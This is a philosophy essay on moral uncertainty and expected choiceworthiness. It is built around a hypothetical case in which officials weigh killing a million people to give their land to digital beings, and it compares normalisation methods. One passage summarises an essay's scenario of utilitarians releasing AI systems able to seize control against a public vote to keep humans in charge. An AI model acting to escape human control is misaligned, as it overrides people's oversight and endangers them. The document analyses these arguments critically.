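Share protects people because the new beings can have almost all of their future without killing anyone. MEC therefore weighs the wrong of killing people only against what the new beings could do with those people's land, so the total welfare at stake can be enormous without putting anyone in danger.

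This is why the two sources of large stakes have different effects:

| Version of the land case | Total V | Gain from Seize over Share | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 10¹² | 10⁸ | about 91% |
| The unclaimed territory is 1,000 times larger | about 10¹⁵ | 10⁸ | about 91% |
| The new beings get 1,000 times more welfare from each unit of resources | 10¹⁵ | 10¹¹ | about 1% |
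| The people's land is a tenth of all resources | 10¹² | 10¹¹ | about 1% |

More territory elsewhere doesn't change what the new beings could gain from the people's land. Bostrom and Shulman make the related point that, on total views of population ethics, it doesn't matter where or when good things happen. So whatever influence we give these views could mostly affect distant galaxies in the far future. More efficient beings are a greater danger, because they could make better use of all land, including the land where people live.

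The last row of the table is a problem for anyone who wants humans to do well, because under MEC, the more resources humans keep, the more there is to gain by killing them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest several minimum shares, which they say are plausible to decreasing degrees, including a quadrillionth of all accessible resources for each person and, more ambitiously, about a tenth for present-day humanity as a whole. Officials with a 2 per cent credence in welfarism would leave the people alone if the people held a ten-thousandth of the resources, but would kill them if they held a tenth. If the officials could take most of that tenth without killing anyone, they would have even less reason not to take it, since a constraint against theft is presumably weaker than one against killing.

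The phrase "99.99 per cent as good" can therefore mislead. MEC adds up amounts of choiceworthiness, not percentages, and a ten-thousandth of an astronomical number is still astronomical. A ten-thousandth of the Virgo Supercluster would be a billion stars, or about one for every eight people now alive. According to Bostrom's larger estimate, those stars could support 10³⁴ simulated lives in a century. Suppose each of these lives is worth one unit, and killing eight billion people counts as a loss of eight trillion units. The break-even credence for killing them to get the stars is then less than one in 10²¹.

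On the same assumptions, MEC would protect humans from officials with a 1 per cent credence in welfarism only if the humans' share could support no more than about 800 trillion simulated lives per century. That is less than a ten-billionth of what one star could support. The Earth alone catches a larger fraction of the Sun's light, about one part in two billion. Bostrom's figures are guesses about technology that may never exist, but if they are anywhere near right, Share offers far less protection than the 91 per cent suggests.

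### When sharing fails

Share also has to last. Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both flourish than to stop one group from trampling the other later. Once the officials have chosen Share, the new beings exist, so their interests count under the rights theory too. If that theory counts extra welfare for them the way it counts lives saved, the gain from taking the people's land could reach its threshold of a billion units. On the original figures, the land would give the new beings only 100 million more units, and killing for it would still be wrong. If V were 10¹⁵, it would give them 100 billion, and even officials certain of the rights theory would have to take the land.

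A believer in rights could reply that the threshold concerns rescuing people from death or serious harm, so no amount of extra happiness for happy beings can reach it. Mathers similarly says that super-beneficiaries probably wouldn't face death or significant suffering if humans kept their resources. But this may depend on the beings. Shulman and Bostrom describe digital minds that could live for a very long time but whose owners soon delete them to make room for newer versions. Such a mind could need the land to stay alive, just as a patient needs a new heart.

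Shulman and Bostrom propose keeping the peace by creating a large majority of digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement. This raises the question of whether it is wrong to engineer a being's preferences so that it consents to having less. They tentatively answer that a programmer, unlike a parent, may have no default and so must choose some preferences for the being.

In other cases sharing is impossible, either because the land is the only resource the new beings could use, as in the original version of the case, or because their project would fail without all of it. Then the only alternative to Seize is Keep, and the break-even credence is again 0.1 per cent.

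It may also be impossible to control the outcome well enough to guarantee each side its share. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay attacking the influence of utilitarianism in AI companies, makes this objection to the 0.01 per cent proposal. In its example, the public votes to limit the power of AI systems and keep humans in charge. Utilitarians who thought these limits would prevent an enormous amount of future welfare might be tempted to release AI systems that could take control, even at some risk of human extinction. The essay concludes that utilitarians who had to choose between humans and blissful AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs.

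A small risk of this kind can undo most of the protection that Share provides. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the people, if they keep their land, will later prevent the creation of the new beings. According to welfarism, choosing Share over Seize then lowers expected value by about 10 billion units instead of 100 million. The break-even credence falls from 91 per cent to about 9 per cent. Seize could also carry a risk, since trying to kill a million people might start a war that ruins the project. If there were a 1 per cent chance of that, and no such risk under Share, even officials certain of welfarism should let the people keep their land.

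## Whether the stakes of two moral theories can be compared

Every break-even credence so far has relied on premise 4, that the stakes on both theories can be measured in the same unit. If nothing could make that true, there would be no ratio of V to D, and so no break-even credence.

There is a general argument that the stakes of two moral theories cannot be compared. On the usual understanding, "A is better than B by as much as B is better than C" means that getting B for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of A or C. If a moral theory ranks such gambles consistently, its ranking fixes the ratios between its differences in choiceworthiness, but not the size of the unit. We could multiply every score on the rights theory by a million without changing how it ranks any options or gambles. D would then be 10¹⁵ instead of 10⁹, and the break-even credence in the land case would rise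 from 0.1 per cent to 99.9 per cent. If a theory is nothing more than its ranking, neither figure is more correct.

MacAskill and colleagues think this argument proves too much, because people compare the stakes of different moral views all the time. In one of their examples, Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong, and now she thinks it is outrageous. A sceptic could say that theft has only moved down Laura's ranking of acts, but ranks alone can't explain why it seems sensible to avoid an act that is probably fine but might be a grave wrong.

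### Common ground

Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli suggested getting a common unit by finding a pair of options whose difference in value is the same on both theories. It is hard to say when the difference is the same. Sepielli proposed that if two theories give the same ratio between two differences in value, each difference is also the same size on both theories.

MacAskill and colleagues show that this rule contradicts itself. They compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Suppose the utilitarian values a life at the number of years lived, and the prioritarian values it at the square root of that number. Annie and Betty are 16, and each will live nine more years if someone saves her. On both theories, saving the second girl adds as much value as saving the first, so the rule implies that saving Annie is worth the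 same on both. Saving her is worth 25 − 16 = 9 units to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 unit to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. But if Annie and Betty are 64, saving Annie is still worth 9 units to the utilitarian and only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian ones instead of nine. Sepielli has since given up the rule.

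The land case has the same problem. On both theories, saving a second life adds as much as saving the first, so the rule implies that saving a life matters equally on both. A second killing is also as bad as the first on both theories, so the rule implies that killing matters equally too. Both can't be true, because killing someone is a thousand times as bad as letting someone die according to the rights theory, and no worse according to welfarism. The figures in the land case are based on the assumption that saving a life matters equally on both theories. If killing mattered equally instead, everything would matter a thousand times more on welfarism than in those figures, and the break-even credence would fall to about one in a million.

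Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that we should compare theories' stakes using the content of the theories, including their claims about why things have the value they do. He holds that two theories can share a category of reasons. If one values pleasure and beauty, and another values beauty and knowledge, we should assume, other things being equal, that reasons to promote beauty are equally strong on both.

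Comparing theories through the values they share can also lead to a contradiction. Suppose that a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge on one theory, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty on a second, and a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure on a third. If each value has the same weight in every theory, then a unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney answers that anyone with credence in all three theories needs some further belief to explain why a value's weight changes from one theory to another. MacAskill and colleagues object that this requires people to have beliefs about how theories compare, which a sceptic says they need not have.

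A theory that values two things can still provide a way to compare theories that each value only one of them. MacAskill and colleagues describe Abel, who is unsure whether pleasure matters, achievement matters or both do, but is certain how to weigh them against each other if both do. It seems reasonable for him to use that weighting to compare the theory that only pleasure matters with the theory that only achievement does.

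This may be the most promising form of common ground for a believer in rights. She can ask how much welfare for new beings it would take to justify one killing if both the constraint and the new beings mattered. If her answer is a billion units, then killing a million people is as bad as losing 10¹⁵ units of the new beings' welfare, and the break-even credence is about 99.9 per cent:

| Basis of the comparison | Break-even credence in welfarism |
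|---|---|
| Saving a life matters equally on both theories | about 0.1% |
| Killing matters equally on both theories | about 0.0001% |
| A bridge theory on which one killing outweighs a billion units of new welfare | about 99.9% |

If a killing is as bad as a thousand deaths that the officials allow, and also as bad as losing a billion units of new welfare, then saving an existing person is worth a million units of new welfare. Under welfarism it is worth one unit. A believer in rights who uses this bridge between the theories must therefore deny that saving a life matters equally on both, and explain why. If she thinks that happy new lives would matter almost as much as existing ones, the bridge brings the figure back to roughly 0.1 per cent.

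All these comparisons depend on a rights theory that weighs killing against other things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on uncertainty, using common ground to compare theories works well when they add up overlapping values, but offers no obvious way to compare utilitarianism with a Kantian theory.

### A universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues defend an account that needs no shared values. They start from physical quantities such as mass. It makes sense to say that an object's mass is twice as great on one physical theory as on another, even though at most one of the theories is right. Some philosophers think facts about mass are ultimately facts about relations between objects, such as one being heavier than another. Others, including Brent Mundy, think each object has its own mass and the relations follow from this. On Mundy's view, a world just like ours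 except that everything has twice the mass would be a different world.

MacAskill and colleagues hold that each option has a certain amount of choiceworthiness, and that moral theories are rival hypotheses about how much. On this view, a right not to be killed can go on the same scale as welfare, however different the reasons behind them, as long as the theory of rights assigns amounts of choiceworthiness at all.

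Rival theories may not use the same scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that a theory's numbers may be only a convenient way to represent how it ranks gambles, rather than amounts of anything. MacAskill and colleagues admit that people should keep some credence in the view that only relations are fundamental, and that theories based on this view may not be comparable with others.

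Even if the scale exists, the officials would still have to work out where the two theories fall on it. Ross suggested inferring this from verdicts about what to do. If someone with 10 per cent credence in one theory and 90 per cent in its rival should follow the first, then the stakes must be at least nine times as large on the first theory. Likewise, anyone sure that officials with 1 per cent credence in welfarism should leave the people alone could infer that V is at most 99 times D. Swamping would then never produce a verdict that we firmly reject.

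MacAskill and colleagues object that we compare the stakes first and then use the comparison to judge what someone should do. They imagine Kate, who is 20 per cent confident that she must give much of her money to the poor. We think she should give it because we already have some idea of how serious it would be not to. If we had to know what Kate should do before we could compare the stakes, the comparison could not help her or the officials decide.

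### Amplification

Two theories can rank every option and gamble the same way and still differ on a universal scale, because everything matters more by a constant factor on one of them. That theory is an amplified version of the other.

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with Sophie, who thinks that everyone's welfare matters but that her family's and friends' welfare matters, say, ten times more. She then comes to believe that everyone's welfare matters equally. She might have decided that her relationships never added any value, so her family matters only as much as strangers do, a view MacAskill and colleagues call Benthamite utilitarianism. Or she might have decided that she should treat everyone as family, so strangers matter as much as her family always did, which they call kinship utilitarianism. The same acts are right on both theories, but everything matters ten times more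 on kinship utilitarianism.

They argue that the difference is real. On Benthamite utilitarianism, killing a stranger is wrong because it reduces welfare, while on kinship utilitarianism it is also wrong because it violates a special relationship. Sophie might fittingly be disappointed to learn that Benthamite utilitarianism is true, but feel a new connection to strangers if she learns that kinship utilitarianism is true. Suppose she has 20 per cent credence in one of these theories and 80 per cent in a non-consequentialist theory. Under MEC, she should act as a utilitarian more often if her 20 per cent is in kinship utilitarianism than if it is in Benthamite utilitarianism.

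Amplification seems at first to help the people on the land. Suppose that officials with a credence of 1 per cent in welfarism also have a credence of 1 per cent in a version of the rights theory amplified a million times. Seize is worse than Keep by 10¹⁵ units on that version, which therefore contributes −10¹³ to the expected choiceworthiness of Seize. This would block Seize even if the officials put all their remaining credence in welfarism. But welfarism can be amplified too:

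| Officials' credences | Expected choiceworthiness of Seize | MEC recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 1% welfarism, 99% rights theory | about +9 × 10⁹ | Seize |
| 1% welfarism, 98% rights theory, 1% amplified rights theory | about −10¹³ | Keep |
| 1% welfarism, 97.99% rights theory, 1% amplified rights theory, 0.01% amplified welfarism | about +9 × 10¹³ | Seize |

A still more amplified rights theory would reverse the verdict again, and so on without end. If the officials spread their credence over amplifications in the same way for both theories, and the average amplification is finite, both sets of stakes rise by the same factor and the break-even credence stays at 1/1001. To protect the people from officials with a 1 per cent credence in welfarism, the average amplification of the rights theory has to be a little over ten times that of welfarism.

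Some ways of spreading credence over possible amplifications of a theory give no finite average amplification. Suppose that, given the rights theory, the officials have a credence of one half that it is amplified by a factor of two, one quarter by a factor of four, one eighth by a factor of eight, and so on. Each possibility adds one to the average, so the average is infinite. If they treat welfarism the same way, the expected choiceworthiness of Seize is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. They can avoid this by making their credence fall faster than the amplification grows, or perhaps by ignoring extreme amplifications.

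### What could justify the credences

MacAskill and colleagues think we should choose between amplifications the way we choose between other moral claims, using intuitions about cases and more theoretical arguments. For example, someone unsure whether to be a utilitarian or a prioritarian should doubt any version of prioritarianism on which a healthy year for a typical person in a rich country matters a million times more than it does on utilitarianism. They also think people who change their minds should keep as many of their other beliefs as they can. If Sophie became a utilitarian because utilitarianism is simpler, Benthamite utilitarianism fits her reasons better, whereas kinship utilitarianism fits better if she was struck by how arbitrary it is that certain people are her family.

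The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry questions whether we could ever have evidence favoring one of two theories that rank everything the same way. Sophie's reasons partly answer this doubt. They may explain why she would choose one particular amplification over another, but they don't give her a precise credence in every possible one.

Another example from MacAskill and colleagues is closer to the land case. Ursula used to think wrongful acts were ten times as bad as wrongful omissions, and now thinks they are equally bad. If she has concluded that omissions are worse than she thought, she might be horrified that, by letting people die, she has been doing things as bad as murder all her life. If she has instead concluded that wrongful acts are less bad than she thought, she might blame killers less.

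An official who begins to doubt the rights theory could move to welfarism in either of two ways. If she concludes that killing is less bad than she thought, the break-even credence is 0.1 per cent. If she concludes that letting people die is as bad as she thought killing was, and amplifies all of welfarism to match, the break-even credence is about one in a million. Both figures are too low to protect the people on the land.

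A better reason to amplify the rights theory comes from Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel, who argue that people have a dignity that only rights can give them, and that utilitarianism leaves it out. If they are right, any harm to a person might be worse on the rights theory than on welfarism. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a form of utilitarianism could give people the same dignity by giving them rights not to be killed and equally strong rights to be saved. But a right to be saved belongs to someone who exists. It's much harder to believe that the new beings, whose welfare makes up almost all of V, have a right to be created. This form of utilitarianism therefore gives the officials a reason to care more about existing people, but not to amplify the welfare that would justify killing them.

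An official who accepts this argument could reasonably think that the stakes of the rights theory are ten or twenty times higher than the land case assumes. If her credence in welfarism is 1 per cent, any factor above about ten is enough to protect the people. But if V were 10¹⁵, she would need a factor of about ten thousand, and it is hard to see how an appeal to dignity could support a factor that large rather than a smaller one.

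### Theories that only rank or forbid

Many people who believe in rights could not say how bad it is to violate one. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the Ten Commandments as an example. They forbid lying about a neighbour and coveting his wife, but they don't assign these acts values or even rank them. A rights theory like this would forbid Seize without providing any D. A slightly richer theory might rank Seize below Keep without specifying how far below.

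In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney calls this the problem of structural diversity and considers three approaches to it. One of them, structural enrichment, adds structure to the theories that have less. The officials would then have to assign a number to the wrong of killing a million people. The theory doesn't provide one, so whoever chose the number would in effect decide the case.

Structural depletion reduces the richer theories to rankings of options. Welfarism would then rank Seize above Keep, but not by any particular amount, so the choice would depend only on the officials' credences, and the people would be safe from officials who are 99 per cent sure of the rights theory. But the officials would also have to ignore the difference between a trivial wrong and an atrocity, even when both theories recognise it.

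Tarsney tentatively defends multi-stage aggregation as the least bad approach. A simple version would first combine the theories that have the same structure and then combine the results. Suppose the officials have 1 per cent credence in welfarism, 59 per cent in the rights theory with numbers, and 40 per cent in a flat prohibition on killing. In the first stage they apply MEC to the two theories with numbers, which gives Seize. If the second stage goes by credence alone, Seize wins by 60 per cent to 40, even though the officials are 99 per cent sure it is wrong. If they moved 20 percentage points from the rights theory with numbers to the flat prohibition, Keep would win by the same margin. It seems odd that people's lives should depend on whether the officials can put a number on the wrong of killing them. MacAskill and colleagues reject using multiple stages and combine all the theories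 at once.

They also suggest treating absolute constraints as mere rankings. An absolute ban on lying would then rank lying as worse than letting ten people die, but not by any particular amount, so a tiny credence in the ban could not outweigh everything else. The same approach would reduce the influence of a small credence in an absolute right not to be killed.

### Scepticism and a different source of numbers

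Edward Gracely and Brian Hedden think the problem of comparing theories is insoluble. In one of Hedden's examples, someone is unsure whether total or average happiness matters. She could increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion, but this would halve average happiness. If a unit of total happiness counts as much as a unit of average happiness, MEC recommends the increase unless her credence in the total view is below about one in 12 billion. Hedden argues that choosing another scale wouldn't help. For any given fall in average happiness, the average view would swamp the total view when the population increase was small, and the reverse would happen when it was large.

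The land case works the same way. At any fixed exchange rate between welfare and rights, welfarism swamps the rights theory once V is large enough. MacAskill and colleagues would reply, as they did with Teller's bomb, that this is no objection to comparing the two theories. They also argue that hard cases can show only that some theories are incomparable, not that all are.

Makins thinks the trouble with comparisons has the same source as swamping and MEC's inability to handle theories without numbers. He calls the idea that we should treat moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty the "Analogical View". Ordinary decision theory starts from how much a person wants various outcomes, whereas MEC takes its numbers directly from moral theories. Some theories have no numbers, others have numbers in different units, and some have numbers so large that they outweigh everything else.

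His remedy is to ask how much the person choosing would want each option if she supposed a given theory was true. She then multiplies the strength of each desire by her credence in that theory and adds up the results for each option, as under MEC. Since all the desires are hers, they are on a single scale. She can have such desires about the Ten Commandments, and they don't have to grow in proportion to the stakes.

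Richard Bradley has argued that comparing desires formed under different suppositions is confused. Makins replies that we easily make such comparisons when we say we'd like to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it rains.

On this approach, an official with a 1 per cent credence in welfarism would seize the land only if she wanted to seize it, supposing welfarism is true, more than 99 times as strongly as she wanted to leave the people alone, supposing the rights theory is true. Most people would probably be too averse to the killing for that. But an official who was thrilled by the new beings and only mildly troubled by mass murder could rationally order the seizure. Makins accepts that people can pursue their ends rationally without being very committed to morality, though we may still criticise them morally.

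The remedy also does little to prevent swamping in someone whose desires match the moral stakes exactly. If she would want Seize a thousand times more strongly on welfarism than she would want Keep on the rights theory, her break-even credence in welfarism is still 1/1001. Makins thinks swamping is less troubling in someone who really has such extreme desires. This may be true when a person is choosing only for herself, but the strength of her desires doesn't make swamping less troubling for the people she would kill.

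### Whether incomparability protects anyone

If V and D have no common unit, the argument for Seize fails, but this does not give the officials an argument for Keep. The expected choiceworthiness of Seize is undefined rather than negative, so MEC recommends neither option, even if the officials are 99.99 per cent sure of the rights theory.

MacAskill and colleagues give an example of the problems that missing comparisons can cause. Someone is 99.99 per cent sure of utilitarianism and has a credence of 0.01 per cent in a view on which there is no fact about how one person's welfare compares with another's. She can save a hundred lives or spare a different person a headache. Suppose one option is better than another only if it comes out ahead however we fill in the missing comparisons. Then saving the lives is not better, because we could fill in the comparisons so that the headache matters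 a trillion times more. Clearly she should save the hundred people, so a lack of comparisons cannot be a good enough reason to leave a choice undecided.

The officials therefore need another way to choose, and the people's safety depends on which one they use. Gracely would have the officials follow the theory they think most likely, which protects the people as long as that is the rights theory. Hedden holds that what the officials ought to do depends on which theory is true, whatever their moral beliefs. On this view, if welfarism is true, they ought to kill the people even if they are almost certain that doing so would be wrong. The officials could also create a common unit by giving every theory the same spread of choiceworthiness.

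The officials could also leave things as they are whenever MEC gives no answer. This would save the people on the land, but under welfarism, leaving things as they are has no special status. The officials would need a reason for this default that doesn't already assume that killing is worse than failing to create.

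## Normalising the stakes

Normalisation gives the theories a common unit by rescaling each to the same spread of choiceworthiness before the officials apply their credences. This is the most direct remedy for swamping, since a theory can then no longer determine the decision just by having enormous numbers.

### Equal say

The usual justification is the principle of equal say. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, describe it loosely as giving theories with equal credence equal influence over a person's decisions. In one of their examples, someone has 99.9999 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 0.0001 per cent in a view on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If saving a life matters equally on both views, she should almost never lie under MEC, even to save billions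 of people. Here the constraint swamps welfare, so equal say can also protect welfare from constraints.

MacAskill and colleagues accept that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly. They therefore use equal say only for theories whose stakes cannot be compared. There is then no fact about which theory has more at stake, and any unit picked without a principle would favour one side. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open the bolder option of normalising even when someone knows how the stakes compare, to stop theories with huge stakes from having too much influence.

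### Equal range

Ted Lockhart proposed the first version in 2000, under the name "principle of equity among moral theories". He thought we should treat every theory's best available option as equally right, and every theory's worst as equally wrong. He compared this to an election, which counts all votes equally however strongly the voters feel.

To follow Lockhart, the officials would give each theory's best available option a score of 1 and its worst a score of 0. They would place the other options in between, in proportion to their original scores, and then apply MEC. They can ignore any theory on which all the options are equally good.

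### Equal variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalise variance, the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. For each theory, the officials would subtract the mean score from every option's score and divide each result by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Statisticians often use the resulting z-scores to compare quantities that have no common unit. The officials would then apply MEC as before.

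One reason to prefer variance is that a theory's range depends only on its two most extreme options. Suppose someone has 1 per cent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism whose value runs from ten billion lives of agony up to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. If we equalise the ranges over all possible options, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. She should then tell the truth, even if her credence in the ban were only 0.000001 per cent. Equalising variance instead reduces the ban's influence, because a theory that puts nearly every option at the top or bottom of its scale has a large variance relative to its range.

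There are also two formal arguments for variance. For the geometrical one, imagine a choice between A and B, and plot each theory as a point whose coordinates are its scores for the two options. Theories on which A and B are equally good lie on a diagonal line and have no influence on the choice. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest measuring a theory's say by its distance from that line. A theory that scores A at −4 and B at 1 is five times as far away as one that scores them at 3 and 4. With n options, the nearest uniform theory gives every option the original theory's mean score, m. The squared distance to it is:

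(x₁ − m)² + (x₂ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)² = n × variance

So theories at equal distances have equal variances. This assumes straight-line distance, which the paper admits is not obviously the right measure. If distance meant the largest gap on any single option, the same argument would support equal range.

The other argument treats credence like votes. Suppose someone who doesn't yet know how she will divide her credence adds a tiny amount to one theory. The chance that this tips her choice from one option to another is proportional to the difference between their scores on that theory. If it does, the improvement by that theory's standards equals the same difference. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to the square of the difference, and averaging over all pairs of options gives a multiple of the variance. Someone who cared only about the chance of tipping the choice would instead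 equalise the average difference between options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude that variance is best, since it is the only measure that both arguments can support.

### The land case, rescaled

When Keep and Seize are the only options, equal range gives 1 to Seize and 0 to Keep on welfarism, and the reverse on the rights theory. If p is the officials' credence in welfarism:

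EC(Seize) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

EC(Keep) = p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

Seize wins only if p is above one half. Equal variance gives the same result, because with two options each theory's standard deviation is the same fraction of the difference between its scores. So officials follow whichever theory has more than half their credence. If they are 99 per cent sure of the rights theory, they leave the people alone, whether V is 10¹² or 10¹⁸.

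Normalisation also removes the influence of the size of D, even where large stakes were protecting someone. Suppose killing the million people would produce a net gain of a single unit of welfare. After normalisation, officials with 51 per cent credence in welfarism should kill them, although with the original common unit they would have needed to be almost certain of welfarism. In Baker's case of the lie, one-third credence in Kantian ethics was enough to require honesty, but after normalisation the woman should lie.

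It does much better once the officials can choose Share, which leaves the people their land (a ten-thousandth of all the resources) and gives the new beings everything else. On welfarism, Share scores 0.9999 and Seize scores 1. On the rights theory, Share scores 1 and Seize scores 0. The officials should choose Seize over Share only if p × 0.0001 is greater than 1 − p, so their credence in welfarism must be just over 99.99 per cent. Equal variance gives almost the same figure if each option counts equally.

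With the original common unit, the break-even credence was 91 per cent, and it fell to about 1 per cent if the people's land made up a tenth of the resources. Under equal range, it would fall only to 91 per cent in the same case. The break-even credence is then 1/(1 + f), where f is the fraction of the resources the people hold, so it never drops below one half.

### A fourth option that nobody wants

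Now suppose the officials could also kill a trillion people in a distant civilisation and replace them with a trillion others who would be exactly as happy. On welfarism this option, Replace, scores 0, the same as Keep. On the rights theory, a trillion killings at 1,000 units each come to −10¹⁵. Neither theory recommends Replace, and nobody has proposed it. But its presence changes the scores under equal range:

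| Option | Welfarism | Rights theory without Replace | Rights theory with Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Share | 0.9999 | 1 | 1 |
| Seize | 1 | 0 | 0.999999 |
| Replace | 0 | | 0 |

Replace is so much worse than Seize on the rights theory that killing a million people now accounts for only a millionth of that theory's scale. On welfarism, the gain from Seize over Share is still a ten-thousandth of the scale. The break-even credence in welfarism therefore falls from over 99.99 per cent to 1/101 (about 1 per cent). Under equal variance, it is about 1.1 per cent if the four options count equally.

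Officials with a 2 per cent credence in welfarism should therefore spare the people if they have three options, but kill them if they also have a fourth that they would never choose. Removing that fourth option, Replace, makes Seize impermissible. This violates the principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on uncertainty calls contraction consistency: a permissible option stays permissible when some of the other options are removed.

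Oddly, a cruder rights theory that simply forbids killing would protect the million people better than one that specifies how bad each killing is. MacAskill and colleagues extend equal variance to theories that only rank options, by scoring each option as the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. A flat prohibition on killing would rank Keep and Share equal top, with a score of 2 each, and Seize and Replace equal bottom, with −2 each. Even after rescaling, officials who divided their credence between this prohibition and welfarism would need about 99.99 per cent credence in welfarism to choose Seize.

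### Sepielli's objections

Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, objected to Lockhart's principle partly because it makes the ranking of two options depend on what else is available and compares values inconsistently from one choice to the next. The inconsistency is large in the land case. When only Keep and Seize are available, 10⁹ units on the rights theory count for as much as 10¹² on welfarism, so each rights unit is worth a thousand welfarist units. Adding Replace lowers that to a thousandth of a welfarist unit. The exchange rate changes by a factor of a million without anyone learning anything new about killing or welfare.

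MacAskill and colleagues reply that if the theories are incomparable, there is no true exchange rate for these figures to contradict. Normalisation is then only a way of reaching a principled decision. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but Sepielli also objected that Lockhart's principle can lead people to courses of action that are worse than others they could have taken.

Suppose the officials, with their 2 per cent credence in welfarism, choose Seize over Share because Replace is available. They kill a million people for an extra 100 million units of welfare. They then face a second choice with only two options, killing 100,000 people elsewhere for a net gain of a billion units or refraining. With only two options, the more probable theory determines the choice, so they refrain. Reversing both choices would have killed 900,000 fewer people and produced 900 million more units of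 welfare. That would have been better according to both theories, and we can establish this without a common unit for comparing them.

Equal variance gives the same two verdicts, so it doesn't avoid the problem. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that several methods that avoid comparing theories' stakes, including variance normalisation, can prescribe a series of choices that has lower expected moral value than the opposite choices according to every theory the person has any credence in.

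### Normalising over all possible options

The obvious way to stop Replace from making a difference is to normalise each theory once, over all the options anyone could face, and use that scale for every choice. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour this "broad" approach. They prove that any "narrow" method, which normalises within each choice separately, can produce cyclic choices. With two options, every narrow method amounts to a majority vote weighted by credence. Someone with credences of 40, 30 and 30 per cent in three theories may therefore have to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C.

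MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the narrow approach, even though two of them also wrote the paper that favours the broad one. They argue that a person can at least roughly compare the options in front of her but has little idea where any of them falls among all possible options. They admit that rejecting narrow methods for violating contraction consistency would be reasonable, but they are not persuaded that violating it is so bad. One reason it is bad in elections, for example, is that it tempts voters to misreport their preferences, which moral theories can't do.

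The broad approach does not work with equal range if a theory's value is unlimited. Sepielli pointed out that such a theory may have no best or worst option. Welfarism is an example. Scaling its range to 1 would reduce every difference between its finite scores to zero.

Normalising by variance works for some unlimited theories, but only if we can say how much each option counts. Otherwise the result depends on how we divide up the options. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which two theories each have a variance of 54 over four options. If we count one option as two, because it can be carried out in two trivially different ways, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2. They solve this with a measure, which gives each option a size so that the sizes add up to 1. Dividing an option then divides its size too, which doesn't change the variance.

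The choice of measure can greatly change the break-even credence. When the four options in the land case have equal sizes, the break-even credence for Seize over Share is about 1.1 per cent. If Replace has a size of only one in a million because it is such a bizarre thing to do, and the other three divide the rest equally, the figure rises to about 82 per cent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the person's fundamental prior, meaning the credences she would have had about options before getting any evidence. This prior would stay fixed as she learns more, but they leave open whether anything besides her own psychology determines it. Two officials with the same moral beliefs could therefore reach opposite verdicts about the million people because they started with different priors.

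Even with a measure over the options, welfarism may not have a finite variance. Suppose the options with stakes of 10ⁿ units have a total measure proportional to 1/10ⁿ, so options with ten times the stakes are a tenth as common. Each tenfold increase in stakes then adds ten times as much to the variance as the one before, so the variance is infinite. It is finite only if the measure shrinks faster than the square of the stakes grows.

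If the variance is finite, the broad approach brings swamping back. Suppose the standard deviation over all possible options is a billion units on welfarism and ten million on the rights theory. Seize differs from Keep by 1,000 standard deviations on welfarism and by 100 on the rights theory, so with only those two options the break-even credence is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Because the exchange rate is now fixed, raising V to 10¹⁵ would lower the break-even credence to about 0.01 per cent.

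Normalising does limit how often this can happen. By Chebyshev's inequality, options that lie at least k standard deviations from a theory's mean have a total size of at most 1/k². Welfarism therefore can't have enormous normalised stakes in most choices. But this limit may not protect people who live on land that could support a trillion units of welfare, since theirs may be one of the exceptional cases.

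### Singer and the Dude

Baker's more basic objection is that normalisation ignores real differences in how much is at stake. He imagines someone who divides her credence equally between two outlooks. One is the view in Peter Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) that people in rich countries should give up a great deal to help those in severe need. The other is Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion based on the hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*, which teaches that life is short and complicated and that people should take it easy. Intuitively, she should put far more of her time and money into helping others than into bowling and drinking white Russians. But normalising the two outlooks gives Dudeism as much influence as Singer's view over what she should do.

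Baker offers a simpler version for anyone who doubts this intuition. A person thinks there is a 50% chance that doing one thing is extremely important, and a 50% chance that she should do another, but only in a very weak sense of "should". If she can't do both, she should surely do the first. Sepielli (2006) had already made a similar complaint about equal range in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*.

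The treatment of indifferent theories makes the problem worse. A theory has no influence if it ranks all the options equally, but as much influence as any other theory with the same credence if it ranks one option above the others by even the tiniest amount. In a choice between Keep and Seize, welfarism would therefore have no influence if V were zero and full influence if V were one unit.

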